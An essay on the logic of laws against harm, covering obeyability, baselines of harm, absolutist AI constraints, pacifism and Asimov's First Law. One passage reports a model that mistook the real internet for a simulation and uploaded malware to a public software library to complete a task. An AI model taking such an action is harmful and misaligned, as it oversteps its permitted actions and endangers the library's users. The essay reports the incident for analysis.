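# Can a law against harm be consistent when the agents it binds are in conflict?

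## What would make a law against harm contradictory?

A law against harm prohibits the agents it binds from harming others. Criminal codes and most moral traditions contain such rules, and some authors have drafted them for machines. "Law" here means any set of rules addressed to several agents at once, whether or not a state enacted it. Whether such a law can be consistent is a question for deontic logic, the study of how obligations, prohibitions and permissions fit together. It also belongs to the philosophy of law, rights and war, where agents under a common rule are often in conflict.

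A law against harm can seem contradictory because such laws usually also permit some harm. A code that forbids killing may also let a soldier shoot an enemy soldier. If the same code binds both soldiers, one clause seems to permit what another forbids. The argument has the following steps.

1. The law forbids every agent it binds to harm anyone.
2. Some of the agents it binds are adversaries of one another.
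3. The law permits an agent to attack its adversaries.
4. To attack an adversary is to harm it.
5. So when one of these agents attacks an adversary, the law both forbids and permits the same act.
6. A law that both forbids and permits the same act is contradictory.

Three terms in the argument need definitions before it can be judged. Adversaries are agents whose aims conflict so sharply that either might gain by attacking the other. An attack is an act meant to harm another, whether or not the act is justified. Harm means making someone worse off than a stated baseline, which for now is how the victim would have fared if the attacker had held back. An attack that misses harms nobody by this definition, so step 4 holds only for attacks that land.

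### Forbidden, obligatory, permitted

In *Norm and Action*, the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright (1963) sorts rules into commands, permissions and prohibitions, according to whether something ought to be done, may be done or must not be done. Commands can also be called obligations. In the chapter *The Analysis of Norms*, he points out that "ought" and "must not" are interchangeable. For example, someone who ought to hold back must not fail to hold back, and someone who must not attack ought to refrain from attacking.

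Many logicians go further and define prohibition and obligation in terms of permission. An act is forbidden when it is not permitted, and obligatory when leaving it undone is not permitted. In symbols, if P(a) stands for "a is permitted", then F(a) = not-P(a) and O(a) = not-P(not-a). On these definitions, step 5 is a contradiction, because it means that the law both permits the attack and does not permit it.

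Von Wright had once accepted that permission is just the absence of a prohibition, but he gave up that view in this book because nobody can list every possible act. New acts become possible as skills and institutions change (he remarks that no one could get drunk before someone had discovered how to distil alcohol), and a lawgiver will never have considered most of them. He therefore distinguished weak permission, where the law merely does not forbid an act, from strong permission, where the lawgiver has considered the act and allowed it, or where the permission follows from other rules in force.

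If "permits" in step 3 means only "does not forbid", then step 3 implies a gap in the law that step 1 rules out. One of the two steps must be false, but the law itself is consistent. The law contradicts itself only if it contains a strong permission, meaning a clause that lets agents attack, as well as the clause that forbids harm.

Even then, the clash differs from a contradiction between two statements, because commands and permissions are neither true nor false. Payette (2017), in *Normative Inconsistency*, locates the fault in what he calls followability. An obligation to do something and an obligation not to do it can both hold without breaking any law of classical logic, but no one can follow both. Žarnić distinguishes two requirements. A set of rules is internally consistent if its obligations do not oppose each other, and externally consistent if it never permits agents to omit what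 it makes obligatory. In the argument above, the alleged failure is external, because the law would both oblige an agent to refrain from attacking and permit it to attack.

### Why a contradictory law cannot guide

In the chapter *Deontic Logic*, von Wright imagines a man walking with a companion who has a rope round his waist. The man drives his companion towards some objects with a whip and hauls him back from others with the rope. If a second man pulls the companion back while the first drives him forward, the companion cannot satisfy both, but the conflict between their wills is not illogical. If one man drives and hauls at the same time, an onlooker will think he is mad or joking. Von Wright concludes that rules can contradict each other only when they come from the same authority and concern the same agent, act and occasion, and that the contradiction then shows that the authority's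 will is incoherent.

If a law leaves someone no way to comply, the idea of obeying it has no meaning for that person. In *Norms and Existence*, von Wright discusses the principle that "ought" presupposes "can" and argues that a person can disobey only where obedience is possible. He suggests that one could say a game with contradictory rules "collapses" once a player reaches a position in which no move would comply with them.

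A permission that clashes with a prohibition does less damage than two requirements that can't both be met. In *Quandaries and the Logic of Rules* (1972), the philosopher C. L. Hamblin imagined a car park with two signs, one telling drivers to leave their keys in the dashboard and the other telling them to remove the ignition key. A driver who parks there is in what he called a quandary, because whatever she does, including nothing, she breaks a rule. He then imagined a pass that says at the top that the holder may go anywhere in the precincts, and at the bottom that security areas are closed. If the security areas are inside the precincts, the pass is inconsistent, but it puts no one in a quandary, since a holder who stays out of them breaks no rule.

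The law in the numbered argument resembles the pass. An agent that never attacks complies with every clause, so anyone content to hold back can follow the law safely. But an agent can't use the law to find out whether it may attack, and a judge can't use it to decide what to do after an attack, because one clause supports punishing the attacker and the other supports letting it go free.

Clashes of this sort occur in real legal systems. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Ava Thomas Wright gives the example of a state that requires drivers to stop at stop signs and forbids them to stop in front of military bases. The rules conflict once a local agency puts up a stop sign in front of a base. Kant wrote that a collision of duties is inconceivable. Wright reads this as a demand on lawmakers and judges, since it is plainly false as a description of actual statutes. On this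 reading, statutes may conflict, but an authority has to remove the conflict before anyone enforces either rule. Logicians also want to remove it because, in the standard logic of obligation, a single pair of opposed duties makes every act obligatory.

### Four standards

*Ten Philosophical Problems in Deontic Logic* (Hansen, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2007) includes the question of when a set of norms is coherent. Four answers matter for a law against harm.

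- A law is *formally consistent* if it never, in any case, both permits and forbids the same act to the same agent.
- It is *sometimes obeyable* if there is at least one possible situation in which the agents can obey every rule.
- It is *always obeyable* if in every situation each agent has some act open to it that breaks no rule, whatever the others do.
- It is *jointly exercisable* if all agents can use all their rights or permissions at once without blocking one another. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner's word for this is "compossible".

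Von Wright's definition combines the demand for formal consistency with something close to the demand that a law can always be obeyed. A set of commands is consistent only if, "under any given condition of application", it is logically possible to do everything the commands require under that condition. A set of permissions is always consistent, because permission to open a window and permission to keep it shut leave the choice to the agent. If a law contains both commands and permissions, the commands must pass the same test as before, and it must be possible to use each permission without disobeying any command. The definition tests each permission separately and does not test whether two agents could use theirs together.

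The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed a far weaker test in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980). In the wording quoted in McConnell's *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* (1988), a set of rules is consistent if there is at least one possible world where the rules are "all obeyable in all circumstances in that world". She also says, more loosely, that rules are consistent if there are possible circumstances in which no conflict will emerge. The first wording requires a whole world without conflict, while the second requires only a situation without conflict, which is what "sometimes obeyable" means here. For a law against harm the difference hardly matters, since a world without adversaries would satisfy either.

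Marcus wanted to show that a moral code can produce real dilemmas without being inconsistent, and under her definition it can. McConnell objects that the definition achieves little else. Defence lawyers must keep their clients' confidences and must also tell the court when a client commits perjury. These duties are consistent by Marcus's test because in some possible world no client lies under oath, but knowing this doesn't help a lawyer whose client has just lied. McConnell thinks people want a code that doesn't recommend incompatible acts in the world they live in.

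Hamblin placed several grades of freedom from quandaries between these extremes. The rule "keep your promises" can put someone in a quandary if they have made two incompatible promises. If a second rule forbids making a promise that conflicts with an earlier one, no one faces a quandary unless somebody has already broken a rule. If the original rule is instead rewritten to cover only promises compatible with earlier ones, no quandary can arise even among people who break rules freely, except in the odd case of two promises made at the same instant. The rewritten rule is always obeyable in the sense defined above. The lowest grade on Hamblin's scale contains rules under which everyone could avoid quandaries if they all cooperated.

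A small example shows how much the standards differ. Two adversaries, A and B, each choose at the same moment whether to attack or hold. If one attacks and the other holds, the attacker defeats the other. If both attack, neither wins, and each does worse than if the other had held.

| | B holds | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | no one is harmed | B defeats A |
| **A attacks** | A defeats B | both are harmed, neither wins |

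Suppose first that the law is only "attack no one". This plain ban meets all four standards. Both agents can hold, neither needs the other's cooperation to comply, and holding is the only thing the law permits.

Adding the clause "you may attack an adversary" turns the ban into a ban with a licence, which is the law in the numbered argument. This law is formally inconsistent because it both forbids and permits A's attack on B. A can still always obey it by not attacking, whatever B does. Both agents can also use their permissions, since they can attack each other at the same time.

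If the added clause is "you must attack an adversary", A breaks a rule in all four outcomes, because holding violates the clause and attacking violates the ban on harm. The law is also formally inconsistent, because whatever is obligatory is also permitted, so the law both permits and forbids attacking. It still passes Marcus's test, because every rule can be obeyed in a possible world where no one has an adversary.

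A law can also be formally consistent yet leave its agents without a safe choice. A mirror law, for example, requires each agent to attack if the other attacks and hold if the other holds. In each of the four possible outcomes, each agent has either obeyed the law or broken it, never both, and if both hold, both have obeyed. But A has to choose without knowing what B will do. Holding breaks the law if B attacks, and attacking breaks it if B holds. If A could see B's move first, it would always have a lawful reply, but the fighting might not end. When the agents take turns, each lawful reply to an attack is a new attack that the other must answer. Von Wright noticed the same pattern in a pair of orders to open a window whenever it is closed and close it whenever it is open. He called them "Sisyphos-orders" and considered them cruel but consistent.

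Finally, imagine a free-for-all, a law that prohibits nothing and permits each agent to defeat the other. No one can break such a law, and it never forbids what it permits. But A can use its permission only if A attacks and B holds, and B can use its permission only if B attacks and A holds, so there is no outcome in which both agents use their permissions.

| Law | Formally consistent | Sometimes obeyable | Always obeyable | Jointly exercisable |
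|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ban | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ban with a licence to attack adversaries | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ban with a duty to attack adversaries | no | yes, where no one has adversaries | no | yes |
| Mirror law | yes | yes | no, if both choose at once | yes |
| Free-for-all | yes | yes | yes | no |

The only entailment among the four is that an always obeyable law is also sometimes obeyable. If every agent always has an act that, whatever the others do, breaks no rule, then all of them can choose such acts together.

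### Conflict within one agent's duties and between two agents'

If the law bans harm but also imposes a duty to attack, A cannot satisfy it whatever B does. If the law instead simply orders each agent to defeat the other, either agent can do its duty if the other holds back, but they cannot both succeed. McConnell, who credits Marcus with first drawing this distinction explicitly, says that a theory has internal harmony if it never gives one agent incompatible duties, and social harmony if it never gives two agents duties that cannot both be carried out. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd has written about the second kind of conflict, between agents, under the name "moral combat".

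A theory can have internal harmony and lack social harmony. Under ethical egoism, the view that everyone ought to do what best serves their own interests, two rivals each ought to gain sole possession of the same piece of land. Act utilitarianism, the view that each person ought to do whatever has the best consequences, can also lack social harmony. In one of McConnell's examples, two parents have each promised a daughter the same kind of doll, the only shop in town has one left, and neither parent knows about the other. Given the consequences each parent can foresee, each ought to buy the doll.

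McConnell thinks conflict within one agent's duties is a more serious fault than conflict between two agents' duties. If A ought to attack and ought to hold, then either these duties do not combine into a duty to do both, or A has a duty it cannot carry out. Deontic logicians are reluctant to accept either. The difficulty does not arise in the same form when the duties belong to two agents, because neither agent alone can choose the combined act. Von Wright is less clear. He says that commands contradict each other only if they address the same agent, but a few pages later he describes an inconsistent authority as one that wants "one or several" subjects to do things that they cannot all do. By that description, a lawgiver who orders A and B to defeat each other has an incoherent will.

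McConnell adds that two enemy soldiers who each feel bound to kill the other are in the relevant kind of moral conflict only if the same moral system binds both. If each takes orders from his own state, there are two authorities and no contradiction. A single law addressed to both adversaries cannot be defended this way, because both are bound by the same authority.

Under this distinction, the contradiction in step 5 of the numbered argument concerns only what A may do: the law both forbids and permits A's attack, even if B is doing nothing. The conflict between A and B only triggers the permission. If the law contained no permission, even a bitter conflict between them would not make the law inconsistent.

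### Which steps one can deny

Step 1 is false of any law that forbids less than all harm. A lawgiver can exempt harm to enemies or harm done in defence, and once the exemption is part of the prohibition, the permission in step 3 no longer contradicts it. Hamblin thought that carefully drafted rules would generally include provisos of this kind, such as "unless this conflicts with a rule of such-and-such a type". But the law then no longer forbids harm to everyone, and someone has to decide who counts as an enemy or what counts as defence.

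Step 2 is an empirical statement, and it can be made false by preventing the agents' claims from conflicting, for instance with boundaries that settle who may act where. Step 4 depends on the baseline for harm. If harm means leaving someone worse off than they had a right to be, then attacking an agent that has lost its right not to be attacked may not count as harm.

Step 5 follows only if the prohibition and the permission come from the same authority and concern the same agent, act and occasion. Step 6 is true if "contradictory" means formally inconsistent, but false if it means impossible for the agents to obey, since they can obey this law by holding.

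Only step 3 remains, and the other premises don't support it. The fact that B is A's adversary gives A no permission. A law whose only rule is "attack no one" does not permit A to strike B, however hostile the two may be.

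## Can everyone obey a plain rule against harm while in conflict?

A and B could always obey the plain ban on attacks, because each could hold. A short proof from two premises seems to extend this result to any number of agents, in any situation, under a law whose only rule is "harm no one".

1. In every situation, each agent can perform a null action, meaning that it does nothing or refuses.
2. The null action breaks no rule of the law, whatever the other agents do.

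In any situation, every agent can perform the null action (premise 1), and an agent that does so breaks no rule (premise 2). All agents can therefore comply at once, so the law is always obeyable. The proof doesn't depend on what the agents want, so it holds for enemies as well as friends. If B attacks A and A does nothing, A is harmed but has obeyed the law, and B has broken it.

The proof also shows why a lawgiver can add many prohibitions without making them conflict. Someone who stays still obeys "attack no one", "steal from no one" and "enter no one's house" all at once. Two obligations to act, however, can conflict, as they do in Hamblin's car park.

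The proof works only for prohibitions on active conduct, which an agent can obey by staying still. It does not show that every law made only of prohibitions can always be obeyed. As von Wright points out, "ought" and "must not" are interchangeable, so a lawgiver can rewrite any obligation as a prohibition. For example, "Do not leave a drowning person in the water" is a prohibition, but someone who does nothing breaks it.

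### Anthropic's hard constraints

Computer scientists have seldom studied a rule against harm as a principle for machines. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) reviews 60 papers and lists only two under "Do No Harm", far fewer than under utilitarianism.

Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, relies on the null-action argument. On 22 January 2026 it published a constitution for Claude, which it uses in training, according to *Claude's new constitution* (2026). *Claude's Constitution* consists mostly of guidance on how to weigh competing considerations, but it also lists seven "hard constraints" that no instruction or argument can override. For example, Claude should never give serious help to anyone trying to build weapons capable of mass casualties, and it should never create malicious code that could do significant damage. Anthropic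 reasons that Claude can always comply with all the constraints because they restrict only its own actions, and refusing violates none of them.

This reasoning depends on every constraint being a prohibition. Anthropic defines hard constraints as things Claude should "always or never do", but all seven current constraints are things Claude should never do. An "always" constraint could make refusal a breach. With the current list, the reasoning also applies to many copies of Claude at once, even if they work for people with opposing interests, because each copy can refuse without the others' cooperation.

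The constraints forbid Claude from assisting an attack with biological weapons, but they don't require it to prevent one. They also forbid it from undermining appropriate human oversight, even if doing so would stop someone else from carrying out such an attack. Anthropic calls these implications unattractive but accepts them for the sake of predictability. It also grants that treating the constraints as absolute may be a mistake in a few cases.

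Outside the seven hard constraints, refusing isn't always safe, because Anthropic also wants Claude to be helpful and warns that excessive caution has serious downsides. So the proof applies to the hard constraints but not to the constitution as a whole, which Anthropic expects to be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory in certain cases".

An agent may also break a rule that it could have obeyed. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (September 2026) describes how Mythos 5, Anthropic's most advanced model, wrongly concluded that it was using a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library to complete a task. The model could have refused. The article, which still treats the January text as current, calls the upload "arguably" a violation of a hard constraint. One reason for doubt may be that Anthropic intends the constraints mainly for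 cases where Claude knows it is violating one or thinks it quite likely that it is, and a model that mistakes the real internet for a simulation may not meet that condition.

### When stopping is dangerous

The premises are harder to accept when a dangerous process is already under way. Suppose a car is heading towards a pedestrian. If its control software sends no further commands, the car will hit her. If the software brakes, it is taking an action, and the car behind may run into the braking car. The null action is also ambiguous, since it could mean sending no command, repeating the last one or bringing the car to rest.

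In such settings, someone has to make stopping safe in advance. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal* reports that, from 12 November 2026, Anthropic's usage policy will require this of businesses that connect Claude to machines. If the equipment could injure someone, a qualified person must be able to monitor and stop it, and the business must make sure the equipment goes into a safe state if the AI loses its connection.

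A lawgiver could also forbid agents to start anything that they can neither stop nor finish safely. A surgeon may decline to operate, but she can't safely stop once she has opened a patient's chest, so under this rule she may begin only if she can finish safely. Like Hamblin's ban on conflicting promises, this rule is meant to keep law-abiding people out of quandaries. But it can't help a passenger who has to take the wheel because the driver has fainted, since no one broke a rule and doing nothing may still kill someone.

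Anthropic's constraints largely avoid this problem because they forbid kinds of conduct, such as writing malicious code, and a model can comply by refusing. A rule against harm forbids a result, which can follow from inaction as well as action.

### Worse off than what?

Whether inactive software harms the pedestrian depends on the baseline. The definition used so far compares how the victim fared with how she would have fared if the agent had held back. Richens and colleagues, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), call this the counterfactual comparative account and describe it as the most widely accepted definition of harm. They prefer a more general version, which compares an act with a chosen default action or policy. If U(a) is how well off the person is after act a, and d is the default, then

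harm of a = U(d) − U(a), whenever this is positive.

If the default is to do nothing, premise 2 is true by definition, because doing nothing is compared with itself and so never harms anyone. But then software that lets a car roll into a pedestrian does her no harm. If the default is instead what a competent driver would do, the software does harm her, and premise 2 is false. A lawgiver therefore has to choose between a definition of harm under which doing nothing is always harmless and one that covers failing to stop the car.

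The counterfactual test has a second weakness when there are several attackers. Suppose A shoots C dead, and B would have done the same a second later if A had held back. C is practically no worse off than if A had done nothing, and B never fired. So on this test neither of them has seriously harmed C, even though A killed C.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, based their definition on causation instead. In the summary given by *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a decision harms someone on the causal account if it is a cause of harm, and on the counterfactual account if she would have been better off without it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) contains a more precise causal definition. It assumes a "default utility", which is the level of welfare that one would normally expect in the situation. An act harms someone if two conditions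 hold:

- the actual outcome is worse for her than the default utility, and
- there is some alternative act such that choosing the actual one over it caused this outcome and not a better one.

A harmed C, because A's shot caused C's death and death is far below the default utility in any ordinary situation. This holds even though B was ready to shoot, because theories of causation in this tradition can hold fixed that B did not fire.

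The causal definition still needs a baseline, because someone has to set the default utility. A lawgiver could set it at what the victim had a right to, rather than what one would normally expect. The next table compares this rights baseline with the do-nothing baseline. It assumes that pedestrians have a right to careful driving, that swimmers have a right to the lifeguard's help, and that no one has a right to win a contract.

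| What A does | Is the other person worse off than if A had done nothing? | Does A leave the other person with less than they had a right to? |
|---|---|---|
| Lets a moving car roll into a pedestrian | no | yes |
| Shoots someone whom B was about to shoot | hardly | yes |
| As a lifeguard, watches a swimmer drown | no | yes |
| Wins a contract that B would otherwise have won | yes | no |

The baselines give different answers in every row. If people had only a right to be left alone, an agent who had set nothing in motion could never violate that right by staying still, and the proof would hold. But if a swimmer has a right to be helped, doing nothing can violate it, and the law then contains a duty to prevent harm. A baseline of rights also requires someone to decide what rights each person has before anyone can apply the law, so a ban on harm that uses this baseline can't settle a dispute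 about those rights.

Some definitions of harm have no fixed default and compare an act with another the agent could have chosen. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines the harm rate of choosing one action over another as the proportion of people who do worse under the chosen action, even if it is better on average. This measure is useful for comparing two options, but a law against leaving anyone worse off than under some alternative could forbid every available act.

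Imagine three treatments, X, Y and Z, for a disease that is fatal without treatment, and three groups of patients of equal size. The first group does best on Z, then Y, then X. The second does best on Y, then X, then Z. The third does best on X, then Z, then Y. Suppose a doctor can't tell the groups apart. If she gives everyone X, two thirds of them would have done better on Y. If she gives them Y, two thirds would have done better on Z, and if she gives them Z, two thirds would have done better on X. Refusing to treat anyone is worst. Every option therefore leaves some patients worse off than an alternative would have.

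Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, found a similar circle in an example with three tuberculosis treatments. Under the counterfactual definition, the second treatment was less harmful than the first and the third less harmful than the second, but the third was more harmful than the first. They recommend a definition based on expected utility, which always ranks the treatments consistently. But expected utility averages gains and losses, so even the best-ranked treatment may leave some patients worse off than another treatment would have.

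### When one side's gain is the other's loss

A case of scarcity shows what the plain rule requires of adversaries. Suppose A and B have both swallowed a fatal poison, and there is only one dose of antidote. Both must decide at the same time whether to reach for it. If only one reaches, that agent lives and the other dies. If both reach, each has an even chance of getting it. The table shows each agent's chance of survival.

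| | B leaves the dose | B reaches |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves the dose** | A 0%, B 0% | A 0%, B 100% |
| **A reaches** | A 100%, B 0% | A 50%, B 50% |

Suppose we measure harm against what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, and count a lower chance of survival as harm. If B leaves the dose, A may take it, since B would have died anyway. If B reaches for it, A may not reach too, because that would cut B's chance of survival from 100% to 50%. The same applies to B. So the law rules out only the outcome in which both reach.

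But A has to choose without knowing what B will do, and only leaving the dose of antidote is certain to be lawful. If both agents leave it, both die and neither has broken the law. As the proof shows, an agent can always obey the plain rule here, but it can be sure of obeying only by giving up anything the other might also try to take.

The result is different if harm is measured against what each agent has a right to. If the dose belongs to A, A may drink it, and B would harm A by taking it. If it belongs to no one and neither agent has a claim to it, neither harms the other by taking it, so the law allows both to try to take it first. In both cases the answer comes from the rules of ownership, and without them the ban on harm doesn't determine what either agent may do.

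### Prohibitions under risk

In the antidote case, A harms B by reducing B's chances. Risks like this are a well-known difficulty for absolute prohibitions, because nearly everything people do puts somebody at some risk. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, points out that a ban on only those acts that are certain to kill would allow very dangerous ones, while a ban on any act that might kill would forbid driving to the supermarket.

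How bad the stricter ban is depends on the baseline for measuring harm. If it forbids any risk of leaving someone worse off than if the agent had done nothing, doing nothing is lawful, but little else is. If it forbids any risk of leaving someone with less than they had a right to, even doing nothing may be too risky, and the agent may have no lawful option.

Barrington wants absolute constraints mainly as a safeguard for AI systems. If a system decides to kill millions of people, the decision is far more likely to come from wrong goals than to be what its designers would want. Such constraints must allow small risks to be workable in practice, and Barrington proposes a four-step decision model.

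1. Give each possible act an expected deontic weight, which measures how far the act is likely to uphold or violate the agent's duties. For instance, killing two people might weigh twice as much as killing one.
2. Round this figure to the nearest multiple of n, where n depends on the context.
3. Choose the act with the best rounded figure.
4. If several acts tie, choose the one with the highest expected value, which measures how good its consequences are likely to be.

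Without the rounding, no benefit could justify even a tiny risk of killing. Suppose killing one person has a weight of −1 and n is 0.1. A drive with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone has an expected weight of −0.000001, which rounds to zero, so the driver can decide whether to go based on the value of the trip. A 50% chance of killing one person has a weight of −0.5, and a 1% chance of killing a thousand people has a weight of −10. Neither rounds to zero. Barrington prefers rounding the expected weight to ignoring small probabilities, because ignoring them would treat a small risk of killing one person the same as an equal risk of killing a billion.

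Barrington illustrates an odd consequence of the model with a case called Ronnie's Revolver. Ronnie has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and he knows that exactly one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is chamber 1, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but many other people will die if he doesn't pull it. If it is any other chamber, pulling the trigger will only frighten Amber, and no one else is in danger.

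If a 1% risk of killing rounds to zero and enough lives are at stake, Ronnie ought to pull the trigger. But if he knew that the bullet was in chamber 1, he ought not to pull the trigger, because he would be certain to kill Amber. If he knew that the bullet was in another chamber, he still ought not to, because he would frighten her for nothing. This violates the sure-thing principle, which holds that if you ought to do something whether or not some fact is true, you ought to do it when you don't know whether the fact is true. Barrington accepts the violation, since only uncertainty leaves Ronnie with a reason to pull the trigger and no duty against it. So anyone who wants Ronnie to save the others should hope that he doesn't check the revolver, because whatever he learned, he ought not to pull the trigger.

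The model changes the absolute ban so that it no longer forbids everything. An agent may now impose a risk of killing that is small enough to round to zero, and someone has to decide how small that is. Another problem, which Barrington notes, is that an agent could replace one act that is certain to kill with a series of acts that each have a small chance of killing. The proposed remedy is to reduce the risk an agent may take according to how much it has already taken.

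This remedy is harder to apply to a law that binds many agents. If a hundred agents each independently impose a 1% risk of death on the same person, her chance of being killed is about 63%. To prevent this, the law would have to make each agent's limit depend on what the others have done, and an agent might then be unable to tell whether its own act was lawful.

If every available act is too risky, under the model the agent should still choose the one with the best rounded figure. Suppose two acts carry almost the same high risk of killing, but the slightly riskier one would also cure billions of headaches. Their weights will usually round to the same number, so the agent should choose the act that cures the headaches. This gives the agent an answer, but the agent still can't always obey the duty, because even the recommended act carries a risk that would be impermissible if there were a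 safer option.

Barrington also suggests building such a system from two components. One would propose the acts that earn the most reward, and the other would veto any that carry too much risk. This design also depends on the null action, since vetoing every proposed manoeuvre in a moving car is no safer than doing nothing.

*Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) replaces an absolute ban with a limit on average harm, for software that helps human experts make predictions. The software can harm a prediction only when the expert would have been right without it, and the method looks for settings that keep the average harm below a limit chosen by the user. Such a limit is practical, but it explicitly allows some harm. Anthropic likewise leaves most uncertain cases to judgement. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly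 send the same message. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million could misuse the answer, because the danger is so great. Other requests are acceptable even if most senders mean harm, because the harm they could do is small.

### Absolute pacifism

Pacifists accept the plain rule and its consequences for victims. *Moral Excuse to the Pacifist's Rescue* (Hereth, 2023) defines pacifism as the view that it is always wrong, all things considered, to physically harm someone who has rights and has not consented. *Against Self-Defense* (Hereth, 2014) defends absolute pacifism, the view that no act of assault is permissible, even in self-defence.

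In the earlier work, an assault must be intentional and direct, so no one can commit one by accident. A ban on assault therefore doesn't forbid driving, and someone who stays still will normally comply with it. The ban also leaves people some ways to defend themselves, such as arguing their own case in court, which is one of Hereth's examples of self-defence.

The usual objection to pacifism is that it leaves victims undefended against anyone prepared to break the rule. Hereth discusses a case in which a villain holds a gun to an armed victim's head and threatens to shoot unless the victim kills the villain. Most people think that the victim may shoot and would not be to blame, and that it would be unreasonable to expect the victim to accept death.

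Hereth replies that most of these judgements are compatible with pacifism if the victim's act is excused but not justified. A justified act is permissible, while an excused act is wrong but the person who did it is not to blame. An excuse adds no permission to a law against harm, so the law would remain formally consistent if a judge found that the victim broke it but imposed no punishment.

Hereth borrows a case from the philosopher Helen Frowe to show that the victim has an excuse. In Frowe's case, a gunman threatens to shoot a hostage unless she kills an innocent third person. Frowe allows that we might excuse the hostage for killing under duress, but denies that the killing would be permissible. Hereth argues that the victim in the first case faces the same choice between killing and dying, so the same excuse should apply. Critics will answer that the villain, unlike the innocent third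 person, poses an unjust threat. Hereth thinks this answer begs the question by assuming that it can be permissible to harm someone because they pose an unjust threat, which pacifists deny.

The comparison has a weak point. Frowe says that we expect the hostage to refuse, even in the face of death. Few people expect the same of the victim in the first case, and duress alone doesn't explain the difference, since both face death. A pacifist could say that this intuition is mistaken, but then the excuse no longer accounts for everything people believe about the case.

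Duress also explains little about rescuers. Many people think that a passer-by may shoot the villain to save the victim. Under one principle that Hereth quotes from Michael Gorr, people are less guilty if they commit a crime to protect themselves or someone close to them from serious injury. A passer-by who doesn't know the victim is protecting neither, so a pacifist who wants to excuse the rescue needs another reason.

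## What changes if the law also requires preventing harm?

A ban on harm alone lets a passer-by watch a murder, as long as she takes no part in it. Some laws also require agents to prevent harm. The best-known example comes from Isaac Asimov, who gave the robots in his science-fiction stories three laws. *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) treats the stories as a thought experiment about designing safe machines, and traces the laws to 1940, when Asimov drew them up with the editor John W. Campbell.

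The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to "allow a human being to come to harm". The Second Law requires robots to obey human orders, and the Third requires them to protect themselves. The First Law overrides the other two, and the Second overrides the Third.

The First Law's inaction clause is in effect a duty to prevent harm. A robot can break that duty by doing nothing, so the null-action proof fails for the First Law.

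### When only an injury can save the victim

Suppose A is about to kill B, and a robot can stop A only by breaking his arm.

| What the robot does | Result | Does it injure anyone? | Does it let anyone come to harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A kills B | no | yes |
| Shouts a warning or calls for help | A kills B anyway | no | yes |
| Breaks A's arm | B lives, A has a broken arm | yes | no |

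Whatever the robot does, it breaks one of the two clauses. Shouting isn't strictly inaction, but if any action satisfied the clause against inaction, a robot could comply with a useless gesture.

The First Law is sometimes obeyable, since a robot can keep both clauses in a world where no one is ever in danger, but it isn't always obeyable. It is also formally inconsistent if a law that requires an end also requires the only available means to it, because the First Law then both requires and forbids the robot to break A's arm. Whether or not that principle holds, the robot is in a quandary, like the driver in Hamblin's car park.

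A defender of the law might reply that no one can "allow" what they are unable to prevent. Some robots reason this way in Asimov's (1950) story "Little Lost Robot", from *I, Robot*. Researchers drop a weight towards a seated man after telling the watching robots that deadly electric cables lie between them and him. The robots stay in their seats because they expect to die before reaching him. But the robot watching A and B can save B, though not lawfully. If "can" means "can without injuring anyone", the inaction clause gives way whenever it conflicts with the ban on injury, so the reply ranks one clause above the other.

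In another story, "Evidence", the robot psychologist Susan Calvin considers a madman who is about to set fire to a house with people in it. She thinks a robot would do its best to stop him without killing him. If he died, the robot might go mad, because it would have broken the First Law in order "to adhere to Rule One in a higher sense".

### Why conflict makes such cases routine

If the law also bound A, and A obeyed it, the robot would not have to choose between A and B. Accidents could still force it to choose, for example if two people fell into a river at the same time. But among adversaries the problem arises constantly, because stopping an attack often takes force.

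The problem gets worse when B defends himself, because A is then in danger too, and the First Law protects A just as much. In "Evidence", the roboticist Alfred Lanning insists that the laws make no exception for the guilty: a robot may not harm a human, "variety skunk, or variety angel". As Clarke points out, a robot might therefore have to restrain an innocent victim to protect the attacker. But if it restrains B, A may kill him.

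The inaction clause also gives power to anyone willing to make threats. In one of Clarke's examples, a person threatens to kill himself unless a robot hurts someone else. Under a plain ban on harm, the robot could ignore him, but the First Law also forbids letting him die.

If harm includes hurt feelings, the law can be impossible to obey even when nobody is violent. In Asimov's "Liar!", two scientists want a mind-reading robot, Herbie, to solve a problem, but they would feel humiliated if a machine solved it. Herbie hurts them whether he gives them the answer or withholds it. When Calvin explains this to him, he breaks down.

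Many buyers of robots would reject the First Law. Singer (2009) noted in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong* that the military funded much of robotics research, and that the purpose of arming a drone with a missile is to harm people.

### Dropping the duty to prevent harm

The simplest fix is to delete the inaction clause, as Asimov does in "Little Lost Robot". Technicians at a research base in space sometimes have to work briefly in gamma radiation too weak to hurt them. The robots keep rushing in to drag them out in case they stay too long. When the radiation is stronger, it destroys the robots' brains. The government therefore orders a few robots whose First Law only forbids harming humans.

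This again makes the law possible to obey in every case, but Calvin sees a loophole. A modified robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, then change its mind and do nothing. The weight would kill the man, and the modified law doesn't require the robot to save him.

A rule against starting anything that one can't finish safely wouldn't close the loophole, because the robot could have finished safely by catching the weight. To close it, the lawgiver would have to judge the robot's whole course of conduct, not each act separately. On this approach the robot has harmed the man, because he is worse off than if it had never dropped the weight. But a robot that has dropped a weight must then catch it, which brings back a limited duty to prevent harm, covering dangers that the agent itself created. Such duties can still conflict, for instance if a robot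 drops two weights and can catch only one. A careful agent can avoid these conflicts by not dropping the weights, whereas under the full First Law other people can force a conflict on it.

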